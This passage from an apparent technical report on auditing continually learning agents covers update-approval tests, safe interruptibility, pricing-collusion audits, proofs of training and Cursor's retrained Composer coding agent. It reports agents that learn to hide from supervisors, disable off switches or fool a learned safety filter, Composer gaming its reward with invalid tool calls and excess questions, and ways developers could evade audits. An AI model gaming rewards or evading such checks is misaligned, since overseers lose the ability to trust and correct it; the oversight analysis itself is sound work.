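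*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) extends this to an unlimited series of updates. If the $k$-th test gets a share of the budget proportional to $1/k^2$, the shares never add up to more than a fixed total, however long the series lasts. With a total of 5%, the last test of the first year would need about six times as much data as a single test at the 5% level, and the last test of the tenth year would need about eight times as much.

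Balachandran's method also reduces the labeling needed for each test. If the old and new models give the same answer to a question, they are both right or both wrong, so only disagreements can change the accuracy. A developer can run both models on live traffic and count disagreements without knowing the correct answers. If the models disagree on at most 0.4% of the traffic, accuracy can't have fallen by more than 0.4 percentage points. If they disagree more often, people label a sample of the disagreements.

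Balachandran tested 785 pairs of models, including fine-tuned language models. With a tolerance of one percentage point, 56% of the audits of acceptable updates in the main experiment needed no labels. Audits of updates with more disagreement needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled all the traffic. Even updates that sounded harmless were worth testing, because one way of compressing a model lowered its accuracy by a median of 14 points.

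The method's guarantee holds only if the decision to label an answer doesn't depend on whether the answer was wrong. A developer could easily violate this condition by mainly reviewing cases that users have complained about.

### Gradual decline through correct approvals

Even if every verdict is correct, the agent can get worse. A certificate with a tolerance of one point allows a loss of just under one point, so ten correct certificates in a row allow a loss of almost ten. The shared error budget rules out only losses larger than the tolerance at each step, so it does not rule out gradual decline, although Balachandran writes that it does.

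Medical statisticians call this decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied it in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, for diagnostic software that updates itself under rules approved in advance. This idea later became the predetermined change control plan. In their simulations, an update was acceptable if it lost no more than 5 points of either sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and gained on at least one of them.

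In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated, so two consecutive updates lower both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and better. The table gives the average final sensitivity over 50 runs.

| The policy compares each candidate with | Steady decline | Alternating quality |
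|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as it allows no updates | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing candidates only with the last version allowed a loss of about seven points in the first simulation. Comparing them only with the original prevented this, but in the second simulation it let the software lose much of what it had gained. The original was poor, so a version could get much worse and still beat it. Only comparing candidates with every approved version did well in both simulations. It also limited the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds.

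Strict approval also delays good updates. When every proposal was 4 points better than the version in use, average sensitivity over the run was 75.3% under the strictest policy and 79.0% when the software accepted everything. Feng and colleagues conclude that no automatic policy of this kind can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit. They suggest that experts re-examine the software every couple of years and let an automatic policy approve updates in between.

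### Certifying a set of updates in advance

An auditor can also certify many possible updates at once. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, consider an owner who wants to replace a model without changing how fair it is. They mainly measure fairness by statistical parity, the absolute difference between the rates at which two groups receive a positive decision. The auditor sees a sample of the current model's decisions and knows the class of models the owner might switch to, but doesn't need to know how the current model works.

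In *weak* auditing, the auditor has to find one model in the class whose parity is as close as possible to the current model's. In *strong* auditing, the auditor has to find all the models that preserve it, which Ajarra and Basu call the prospect class. If $\mu(f)$ is the parity of model $f$, and $f^*$ is the model in the class $\mathcal{F}$ that best matches the current one, the prospect class is

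$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : |\mu(f) - \mu(f^*)| \le \epsilon\}.$$

The owner can then switch among these models as often as they like. Because $f^*$ stays fixed, parity can't drift the way accuracy did when each version only had to match the one before it.

The number of examples an audit needs depends on how flexible the class is. For a finite class, weak auditing needs on the order of $(18/\epsilon^2)\ln(8|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)$ examples. With $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$, that is about 86,000 examples for a class of a thousand models and 136,000 for a class of a million. For infinite classes, the number depends on a measure related to the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible combination. For example, straight lines that divide a plane have a VC dimension of 3.

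Ajarra and Basu prove that classes with infinite VC dimension are neither weakly nor strongly auditable. Neural networks of a fixed size have finite VC dimension, so this result does not apply to most practical models. But if an owner wants permission to switch to a network of any size, no auditor can certify that from a sample.

Strong auditing is hard even for many classes with finite dimension. In experiments, Ajarra and Basu sampled models from the class and estimated what fraction preserved parity. The estimates were accurate, but an owner who knows the fraction would still have to test a particular update to find out whether it is permitted.

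### A property that no single policy shows

The constraints so far apply to policies, so an auditor could in principle check them in a snapshot of the agent. Safe interruptibility instead concerns how an agent changes after people intervene.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts down the outdoor robot and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. The person wants to protect the robot, not to teach it that outdoor work is bad. A safely interruptible agent eventually learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

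Whether the robot does so depends on its learning rule. Two common rules keep a table $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, Q-learning moves the entry towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the weight given to future rewards. Sarsa moves it towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

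where $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next.

Suppose that each day ends after one task and $\gamma = 0.9$. Outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. Q-learning uses the better of the two, so it values going outside at $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ and prefers it to sorting. Sarsa includes the forced shutdowns in its average, so it values going outside at $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ and learns to stay inside. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses the action that the robot's own policy would have chosen, which also gives a value of 0.9.

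Suppose two robots have identical value tables, but one updates its table with Q-learning and the other with Sarsa. They have the same policy today, and both stop when someone presses the stop button, so no test of their current behaviour can tell them apart. But after a few rainy weeks of being stopped outdoors, the Sarsa robot will avoid going outside. An auditor can predict this only by reading the update rule.

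Whether a method ignores interruptions depends on whether the forced actions enter its update. Researchers first attributed the difference to Q-learning being off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the modified Sarsa also ignores interruptions, even though it is on-policy. Methods that simply search for the policy with the highest total reward respond to interruptions most strongly. They can favour policies that hide from the supervisor, disable the off switch, or even just look harmless to someone inspecting them.

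Langlois and Everitt also mention an agent that learned to fool a filter meant to block its dangerous actions. The filter was a learned model. A shield with a safety proof can't fail this way as long as the model of the environment is right, so an overseer shouldn't treat the two as equivalent.

Safe interruptibility has drawbacks. If a person always presses the button in some situation, the agent never finds out what would have happened there, so Orseau and Armstrong let it ignore a shrinking share of the presses. Under one schedule that satisfies their proof, it ignores up to 10% after 100 visits to a situation and up to 1% after 10,000. The proof also assumes that the agent can get back to any situation, and it guarantees correct behaviour only in the long run. According to Langlois and Everitt, an agent that ignores changes to its actions won't learn to avoid damaging itself, because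 damage changes its actions too.

### When the proof's model is wrong

Premise 2 of the argument for auditing the rule was that the guarantee holds under deployment conditions. Decades ago, control engineers learned how easily this can fail with adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings while flying an aircraft or running a chemical plant.

In November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up in flight after its adaptive control system began to oscillate and kept its gain (the strength of its corrections) too high. No one had proved that the system was stable, so one could hope that a proof would prevent such failures. By around 1980, theorists had proved that several adaptive rules would keep a machine stable even if its exact characteristics were unknown.

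Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein (1985) showed what these proofs had left out. In their main example, the designer assumes that the machine responds to commands with a lag of about one second, which engineers write as $2/(s+1)$. The real machine has a further lag of roughly a tenth of a second:

$$\frac{2}{s+1} \cdot \frac{229}{s^2 + 30s + 229}.$$

The controller feeds the output back with a gain $k$, which the learning rule adjusts. In the assumed machine, every positive $k$ is stable, so the proof has no reason to limit it. In the real machine, the feedback loop is stable only if

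$$31 \times 259 > 229 + 458k,$$

which means that $k$ must stay below about 17. The rule raises $k$ in proportion to the product of the tracking error and the output. A small, steady vibration appears in both, so their product is positive on average and $k$ creeps upwards. In the simulations, it eventually passed the limit and the system became unstable. The theorem was correct, and the controller followed the rule exactly. But real machines always have some small lag or vibration that the model omits, so Rohrs and colleagues concluded that these rules would probably fail in practice if engineers used them as published.

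Brian Anderson's *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and Their Resolution* (2005) places this example in a longer history. An early method for aircraft, known as the MIT rule, worked in some conditions and became unstable in others, and for years nobody could explain exactly why. Other adaptive controllers ran well for long periods, suddenly oscillated, and then recovered. This "bursting" occurs when a process varies so little that its data don't reveal much about the right settings. The controller's settings then drift until the system misbehaves, which produces the data the controller needs to correct itself.

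The repairs include adapting slowly, ensuring that the signals are informative, and pausing adaptation when the error is no larger than the noise. Engineers can also cap the settings. An invariant of $k \le 10$ would have kept the gain in the example from reaching 17. However, a cap may not be enough if the rule changes the gain quickly, because rapid switching between individually stable settings can cause instability. An auditor who tested each setting separately would miss this problem.

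Statistical tests of updates similarly depend on future data resembling past data. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier approval policies control errors only if all the data come from the same distribution. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of the models change over time, their strictest policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while software that never changed ended at 77.3%.

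Balachandran's 95% intervals should miss the true value in at most 5% of runs, but they missed it in 15.9% when the traffic changed in sudden bursts. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 inputs lowered the miss rate to 6.5%. The overseer therefore has to keep checking the proof's assumptions during deployment, even though the proof needs checking only once.

### What nobody wrote down

An invariant protects only what someone was able to write down and measure. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't address undesirable behaviour the user never considered. Their insulin constraint, for example, concerns only low blood sugar. A program that never recommended insulin would satisfy it, although high blood sugar is dangerous too. Only the program's objective discourages such a policy, and the guarantee doesn't cover the objective.

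Even a carefully defined measure can miss what people care about. A lender that approves 60% of men and 50% of women has a statistical parity of 0.10, and so does one that approves 50% of men and 60% of women. An update that moves a lender from the first pattern to the second preserves the certified property exactly but reverses which group is disadvantaged.

Seldonian algorithms make it easier to specify constraints, because users can mark bad outcomes in a log without explaining what caused them. But someone still has to notice them. In *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, Bharadhwaj (2022) expects robots to violate human preferences in increasingly subtle ways, which would make bad outcomes harder to notice.

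There is often no exact way to measure whether open-ended text meets a constraint. Balachandran's guarantees exclude chat systems whose quality depends on a judge's opinion. A shield could stop the coding assistant CodeBot from deleting a customer's files, because a program can recognize a deletion. But nobody has an equally exact test for malware, since the same code might help a security researcher or a thief.

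## Checking that an agent follows the stated rule

A proof about a learning rule applies only to agents that run that rule. An overseer who receives a rule and a proof from a developer therefore still has to check that the agent runs the stated rule, which is premise 1 of the argument for auditing the rule. Pricing software is a good test case because sellers have an obvious motive for hiding what their programs do.

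### Reading, running and wrapping the program

When people set prices, a court can't see the strategy in their heads, so it looks for evidence that they talked to each other. A pricing program's strategy is in its code and data, so a regulator could in principle examine it directly, by reading the code or running the program on test inputs. But as Hartline and colleagues point out, a neural network's code reveals little, and a seller can game the tests.

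Reading a program works better for simple learners. Anyone with a Q-learning program's table of values can see which price it currently prefers in each situation. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* also describes a form of code inspection in which the regulator publishes a formal specification that excludes collusion, and each seller submits a machine-checkable proof that its program meets it. The regulator then doesn't have to understand the program. But someone has to write a specification that excludes collusion and still allows ordinary competition, and a seller may submit a program other than the one that sets its prices.

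*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) shows how much an auditor can learn from test inputs. It studies two sellers whose programs set each price based on the previous round's pair of prices. The auditor freezes both programs, feeds them every possible pair, and draws an arrow from each pair to the pair they produce next. With three prices per seller, there are nine pairs. In a competitive example, all nine arrows lead straight to the pair where both sellers charge the low price. In a collusive example, the sellers punish any price cut with a round of low prices before returning to the high price, so all eight routes back to the high price pass through one punishment pair. An auditor can look for such bottlenecks without knowing the sellers' costs, the demand, or which price is which.

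The researchers then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners with fifteen prices each. Three measures of the graph's shape, including the size of the bottleneck, had correlations between 0.57 and 0.67 (ignoring the sign) with an index of how far profits exceeded the competitive level. These measures could help a regulator decide which sellers to investigate, but the correlations are too weak to convict one, because even a correlation of 0.67 accounts for less than half of the variation in the index.

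The method also misses collusion that relies on permanent punishment. If a single price cut ends the high prices forever, most of the graph leads to low prices and looks competitive. In the three-price game, 27 of the 28 equilibria that the method classifies as competitive are of this kind.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn also found that collusion broke down when they paired programs that had trained with different rivals. A regulator who tested one seller's collusive program against a stand-in rival might therefore see competitive prices. Because the auditor has to freeze the programs first, such a test is only a policy audit.

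A regulator could require a seller to add a *pricing wrapper*, a program that gives any pricing algorithm a no-regret property, instead of checking which rule the seller uses. The seller's own algorithm recommends a price, and the wrapper decides whether to post it. For each price it has posted, the wrapper estimates how much more the seller would have earned by always posting a different price instead, or by following the recommendation, and it shifts towards whatever would have earned more. If the recommendations are good, the wrapper ends up following them most of the time. If they depend on a rival's promise not to cut prices, the wrapper undercuts the rival, because that earns more in the current round.

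With a wrapper, as with a shield, the overseer doesn't have to verify the seller's own algorithm. But the wrapper's guarantee takes effect only after many rounds, and the wrapper has to try unprofitable prices to estimate demand. It also optimises immediate profit, so it would raise a new shop's prices even if the shop had a good reason to keep them low this year, such as attracting customers for next year.

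### Auditing the seller's log

Hartline and colleagues avoid the program altogether and use its log. The regulator sets a target $r$ for swap regret per round and estimates from the log whether the seller met it. (According to Hartline, a regulator could audit external regret in a similar way, but sellers who manipulate their rivals could pass that audit.) The refined version of the audit works as follows:

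1. In each round, the seller logs the price it posted, the probability it gave to each price, and its sales.
2. The regulator estimates what each price would have sold. If the seller posted a price that had probability $\pi$, the regulator divides the sales by $\pi$. The other prices that had some chance count as zero in that round.
3. If a price had no chance of use, the regulator gives it the estimated sales of the next lower price that had some chance. If there is no such price, the regulator assumes that every buyer would have bought.
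4. For a given cost per unit, the regulator works out how much more the seller would have earned by replacing each price, wherever it was used, with the best alternative.
5. The regulator repeats step 4 for every plausible cost and keeps the lowest result.
6. The regulator adds a margin for error. The seller passes if the total is at most $2r$.

For example, suppose a seller's log for 1,000 rounds looks like this:

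| Price | Probability in each round | Rounds posted | Sales | Estimated chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.1 | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 0.60 | 0.8 | 800 | 320 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 10% |

Each of the 70 sales at 0.40 counts as ten, because the seller posted that price only one time in ten. The estimate is therefore 700 sales in 1,000 rounds.

If the seller has no costs, its best price is 0.40, which gives an expected profit of 0.28 per round, against 0.24 at 0.60 and 0.08 at 0.80. Replacing 0.60 with 0.40 would have gained 0.04 per round in 80% of the rounds, and replacing 0.80 with 0.40 would have gained 0.20 per round in 10% of them. The estimated regret is therefore 0.032 + 0.020 = 0.052 per round. If the seller's cost is 0.20, its best price is 0.60, and the estimated regret is only 0.012, all of it from trying the other two prices. A regulator who knows only that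 the cost is between 0 and 0.30 has to use the lower figure.

Now suppose that the seller never posted 0.80, and posted 0.60 in those rounds instead. At most 40% of buyers would have paid 0.80, since demand doesn't rise with the price. The regulator assumes that the full 40% would have, which makes 0.80 look like the best price and raises the estimated regret to at least 0.076. The log is consistent with this assumption. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* proves that no audit can reliably catch high regret while giving sellers the benefit of the doubt about prices they never tried.

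Small gaps do little harm. A shop that charges $2.99 but never $3.00 looks as if it could have earned at most one cent more per sale.

The seller must also have drawn each price from the probabilities it logged. Suppose it can tell which buyers won't pay 0.50, and posts 0.50 only to them. Its log will show that nobody buys at 0.50, so a collusive price of 0.60 will look like the best choice. Hartline and colleagues assume that the seller drew its prices correctly, and note that it could prove this with cryptography. For example, it could commit to a list of random numbers before the run and reveal the list afterwards. So the regulator needs to verify the small part of the program that draws the prices, but not the pricing rule.

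If a seller didn't log its probabilities, the regulator can estimate them by counting how often the seller posted each price over a short period. This works if the probabilities change slowly, as they do under multiplicative weights with a small learning rate. How to test whether they change slowly is still an open question.

### How much data the audit needs

The margin for error in step 6 can be very large. Let $k$ be the number of prices, $\bar p$ the highest price, $\pi$ the smallest probability that the seller gives to any price it uses, and $1-\alpha$ the confidence level. If the smallest probability is the same in every round, the margin after $T$ rounds is

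$$\delta_T = k\bar p\left(\frac{1}{\pi}+1\right)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2k^2/\alpha)}{T}}.$$

At 95% confidence, the margin for the 1,000 rounds in the table is about 2.9, but the seller can earn at most 0.80 in any round, so it would fail however well it priced.

The main theorem of the refined audit gives a number of rounds that is enough:

$$T \ge 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi}+1\right)^2.$$

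With this much data, a seller whose pessimistic regret at its true cost is at most $r$ passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A seller whose pessimistic regret is at least $2r$ at every plausible cost fails, also with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The theorem gives no guarantee for sellers in between.

Suppose there are 19 prices up to 0.95, the target is $r = 0.003$, the confidence level is 95%, and the seller spends 1% of its rounds trying prices at random, so $\pi = 0.01/19$. The theorem then requires about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ rounds, which would take 79 million years if the seller posted a new price every second.

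Experimenting with prices more often reduces the amount of data needed but costs the seller more. If the seller experiments in 10% of its rounds, it needs only about a hundredth as much data. But in the two-seller market from the discussion of swap regret, these experiments would cost Seller 1 about 0.0065 per round even at competitive prices. That is above the pass mark of 0.006, so the experiments alone would make the seller fail. Hartline and colleagues prove that a seller can add experiments to any sufficiently robust algorithm at little cost, but whether that cost is low enough depends on how strict the pass mark is.

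A coarser audit is much more practical. With three prices up to 1, a target of 0.05 and a probability of at least 0.1 for each price, about 5 million rounds are enough. But that target is far too loose for the two-seller market, where collusion produces regret of about 0.01.

The theorem covers the worst case, so it probably overstates how much data a regulator needs in an ordinary market. In a million rounds, a seller that experiments 1% of the time tries each unusual price about 526 times, give or take 23. This variation of about 4% would typically shift the estimated profit from an alternative price in the two-seller market by about 0.008. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take roughly 60 million rounds in a steady market, which is a large number for a shop but not for an online advertising exchange. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* also recommends the audit for online markets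 with very frequent sales, and leaves finding a better bound as an open problem.

### Two sellers that collude in a simulation

The researchers tried the audit on a simulation of the two-seller market. Both sellers used a simple form of Q-learning that keeps one score per price. In each round, a seller posts the price with the highest score, except that 1% of the time it picks a price at random. It then moves a price's score 5% of the way towards the profit from that price plus 0.99 times the highest score in its table. The rule doesn't account for the rival's learning, so the scores are inaccurate, which lets the sellers drift to high prices without communicating.

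After a million rounds, the sellers had usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Their profits per round were 0.169 and 0.122, instead of 0.159 and 0.114.

Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, well above an illustrative pass mark of 0.006, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. The seller therefore passes if the regulator considers a cost of 0.3 plausible.

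As before, the collusive price would be competitive if the seller's cost were higher. When the rival charges 0.65, a price of 0.60 is the most profitable of the 19 for any seller with a cost between about 0.21 and 0.31. Even a small error in the regulator's estimate of the cost matters. At its true cost, Seller 1 could have gained about 0.006 per round by cutting its price to 0.50, but if the regulator believes the cost is 0.15, the best available gain appears to be only half as large.

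The researchers suggest that regulators investigate sellers' costs separately. They also point out that pricing software suppliers could log the costs their customers enter. This would help if customers enter their true costs, as the simulated sellers did.

The simulation also compared the estimate with the pass mark without the margin for error. After a million rounds, that margin would have been about 150, too large for any seller to pass. The simulation therefore shows that the estimates can separate collusion from competition when costs are known, but it doesn't show that the formal test works with a realistic amount of data.

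### Why one log can't reveal the rule

With enough data and good information about costs, the audit measures the regret of one run. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* proves that the audit cannot, in general, measure the regret of the rule that produced the run.

No method can accurately estimate every pricing rule's regret from a single log, however long the log is. Suppose one could, and consider two rules with different regrets in the same market, say 0 and 0.02 per round. Given a long enough log, the method must return a number close to 0 for the first rule and close to 0.02 for the second. Now consider a third program that flips a fair coin before the first round and follows one of the two rules from then on. Half of its logs look exactly like the first rule's and half exactly like the second's, so the method returns about 0 half the time and about 0.02 the other half. But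 the program has a single regret, averaged over the coin flip, and that number can't be close to both estimates.

More data doesn't help, because the program flips the coin only once and the log contains no record of what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. Giving every price some chance in every round doesn't help either.

The researchers accept this limit. Under their audit, a seller that flipped such a coin but happened to follow the competitive rule would not be penalised, even if a regulator discovered the flip. They call this a consequentialist standard. It makes sense for competition law, since buyers paid competitive prices, but it is much less useful to an overseer who wants to know what the agent will do next, because the agent may flip the coin again when it restarts.

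The proof applies only to a single log, so an overseer can avoid the problem by collecting several. If the coin is fair and each run starts with a new flip, ten runs have a 99.9% chance of revealing the collusive rule. If the program chooses the collusive rule only one time in a thousand, the overseer needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, and each run has to be long enough to audit. Software that many shops use produces repeated runs in ordinary use. But a dishonest developer could replace the coin with something that stays the same in every test, such as the customer's name, so that the program always competes in the laboratory and always colludes for one particular customer.

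Reading the code is a more direct solution, because the coin flip has to be somewhere in the program. The overseer then needs evidence that the deployed program is the one it read. Some computer chips can provide this through *attestation*, in which the chip signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. If the overseer has read the code and found no coin flip, attestation rules out the secret coin, provided that the overseer trusts the chip and the program doesn't load further instructions from elsewhere. Without access to the code, attestation proves only that the same unknown program is still running.

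### Proofs of training

A developer can also offer direct evidence of how an agent learned. In one approach, called proof of learning, the developer saves the agent's weights at regular intervals, along with the data used between saves. An auditor then picks some of the steps and repeats them. If the results match the saved weights, the developer probably carried out those steps as described.

Repeating only a sample of the updates makes the audit practical, but it can miss tampering. Suppose a developer tampered with 10 of 10,000 updates. An auditor who repeats 100 updates chosen at random has less than a 10% chance of finding any of them, and would need to repeat about 2,600 for a 95% chance.

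A dishonest developer can also exploit rounding errors. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor has to accept small mismatches, and the developer can hide changes within that tolerance. If each update may be off by 0.0001, 10,000 errors in the same direction can shift a weight by 1. A developer could also try to construct a false history for a finished model, choosing the intermediate weights and data so that each step passes the check.

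This approach also requires the auditor to see the data and weights. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this by convincing the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights and data without disclosing them. The developer then proves that applying the stated update rule to the committed data gives the next committed weights. The auditor can check the proof without repeating the calculation.

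Such a proof rules out a secret coin flip because the statement being proved specifies the rule. The developer must also commit to its random numbers in advance. Otherwise it could train many versions with different random numbers and provide a proof only for the one it liked best.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because it involves many steps that depend on each other and often on chance. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) reports that a very simple model, which only has to recognise whether a handwritten digit is a zero, trained in less than 20 seconds, but verifying the training took hours.

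*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is small by current standards. At that rate, proving a thousand steps would take more than ten days.

Proofs take much less computation when training changes only a small part of the model's weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies them to this kind of fine-tuning. Each step took between 17 and 31 seconds to prove, depending on the size of the trainable part. At the faster rate, proving 10,000 steps takes almost two days, but a laptop can check the combined proof in about 0.13 seconds. A developer that released an updated model every two hours, as Cursor does, could prove about 430 such steps between releases on one machine of this speed. Proofs are therefore becoming realistic for some continually learning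 agents, but not for the full training of large models.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving a finished model's test results instead. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the model does on them. Because the developer commits first, it can't adjust the model to the test. Proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But this is a policy audit with better privacy, so it gives no information about how the model learned, and the developer would need a new proof after every update.

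Even a complete proof of training doesn't show that the training data is real. A developer could commit to made-up customer feedback, apply the stated rule to it correctly and prove that it did so. Users also need to know that the model answering them is the one in the proof. Other zero-knowledge systems can prove that a committed model produced a particular answer, but this requires extra computation for every answer.

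### Lessons from privacy software

Developers may also run the wrong rule by mistake. The best evidence of this comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about procedures that use personal data. It resembles a regret bound in that it describes the procedure and not any single result. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set $A$ of possible results,

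$$\Pr[M(D) \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in A] + \delta.$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, someone who sees the result can learn very little about whether it used a particular person's data. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise in proportion to the procedure's *sensitivity*, the most that one record can change the result.

For example, suppose a program publishes the total age of a group of patients. If nobody is older than 100, one person can change the total by at most 100, and suitable noise on that scale gives $\varepsilon = 1$. Now suppose the programmer forgot to enforce the limit and a typo records someone's age as 1,000. That record changes the total by ten times as much as the noise was designed to cover, so the true $\varepsilon$ is 10. The probability of a result could then change by a factor of about 22,000 instead of 2.7. The theorem about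 the noise is still correct, but the program doesn't meet its conditions.

An auditor can't detect this mistake from a single published total, just as they can't measure a pricing rule's regret from a single log. Auditors therefore run the procedure many times with and without one person's record, and guess from each result whether the record was included. Suppose $\delta$ is zero and the auditor wrongly says the record was included in 1% of the runs without it. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the auditor can correctly recognise at most 2.7% of the runs with it. If the auditor reliably recognises 10%, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 2.3, so the claimed guarantee is false.

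Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, point out that complex software needs too many runs for this method, and that a failed test doesn't show where the fault is. They look inside the program instead:

1. Run the program on one dataset and record the output of each step that adds noise.
2. Change one person's record and run the program again, but replace the output of each noisy step with the recorded one.
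3. Check whether anything else changed. The rest of the program should see only the noisy outputs, so any difference means that private data has leaked past the noise.
4. Compare the data that entered each noisy step in the two runs. If they differ by more than the declared sensitivity, the program adds too little noise.

Researchers audited 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations that undermined the promised guarantees. Specialists had written these libraries to protect privacy, and anyone could inspect the code. An overseer should therefore not take a developer's word that an agent implements a theorem correctly, even if the developer is honest and competent.

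A zero-knowledge proof wouldn't solve this problem. Cebere and colleagues note that such a proof can show that a program matches its description, but not that the description justifies the guarantee. If the description of the patient program also omits the age limit, the proof will still succeed.

An auditor can also test a learning rule by checking its update step directly, which may not require running the agent for long. For multiplicative weights, the auditor can give the update step any set of weights and losses and check that it multiplies each weight by the right factor. This covers far more histories than testing whole runs, because every history consists of such steps.

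The auditor needs to see everything the agent stores. Suppose a goalkeeper program secretly stops diving after three kicks in a row to the same side. Its two weights depend only on the difference between the numbers of kicks to each side, so it also has to keep track of the most recent kicks. An auditor who can inspect its whole memory would find information that the stated rule doesn't use.

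## Language-model agents that learn in deployment

An auditor can read the goalkeeper program's entire state because it is only a few numbers. A large language model has billions of weights, and no one has proved a regret bound for such a model in open-ended use. The four premises of the argument for auditing the rule still apply, but a commercial coding agent shows how one of them can fail.

### A coding agent retrained every five hours

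In March 2026, the company Cursor described how it retrains Composer, an agent that edits a programmer's files and runs commands, on the reactions of its users. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each cycle has five steps:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights), and Cursor collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from these sessions.
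2. Cursor converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. A training program adjusts all the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint to users.

Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, but it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Training on live sessions removes the need to simulate the user. The cycle takes about five hours, and it has to be fast because the method works best on data that the current model produced.

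Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are improvements for users, but none of the three measures would reveal a security flaw the user hadn't noticed.

Cursor had already used the method on Tab, its code-completion tool, and explained the learning rule in more detail there. The rule is a *policy gradient*. Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $R(s,a)$ be the reward. The average reward $J$ then changes with the weights at the rate

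$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\bigr].$$

The training program can estimate the right side from logged actions and rewards, as long as the current model chose those actions.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified example of a reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

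$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

A model that maximizes this reward shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28$ is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

An overseer could have predicted the direction of this change from the reward, without testing any checkpoint. Composer's reward was harder to get right.

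### Two loopholes in the reward

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so those examples never brought a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, an honest attempt earns $2p - 1$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below 1/2. In the simplest form of the policy gradient, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. A broken call is therefore better than an honest attempt on any task the model fails more than half the time. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, which earn −1 in this example, so an honest attempt is never worse.

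The other loophole involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. The loophole was very similar to a deliberate feature of Tab's design, which gave zero reward for doing nothing.

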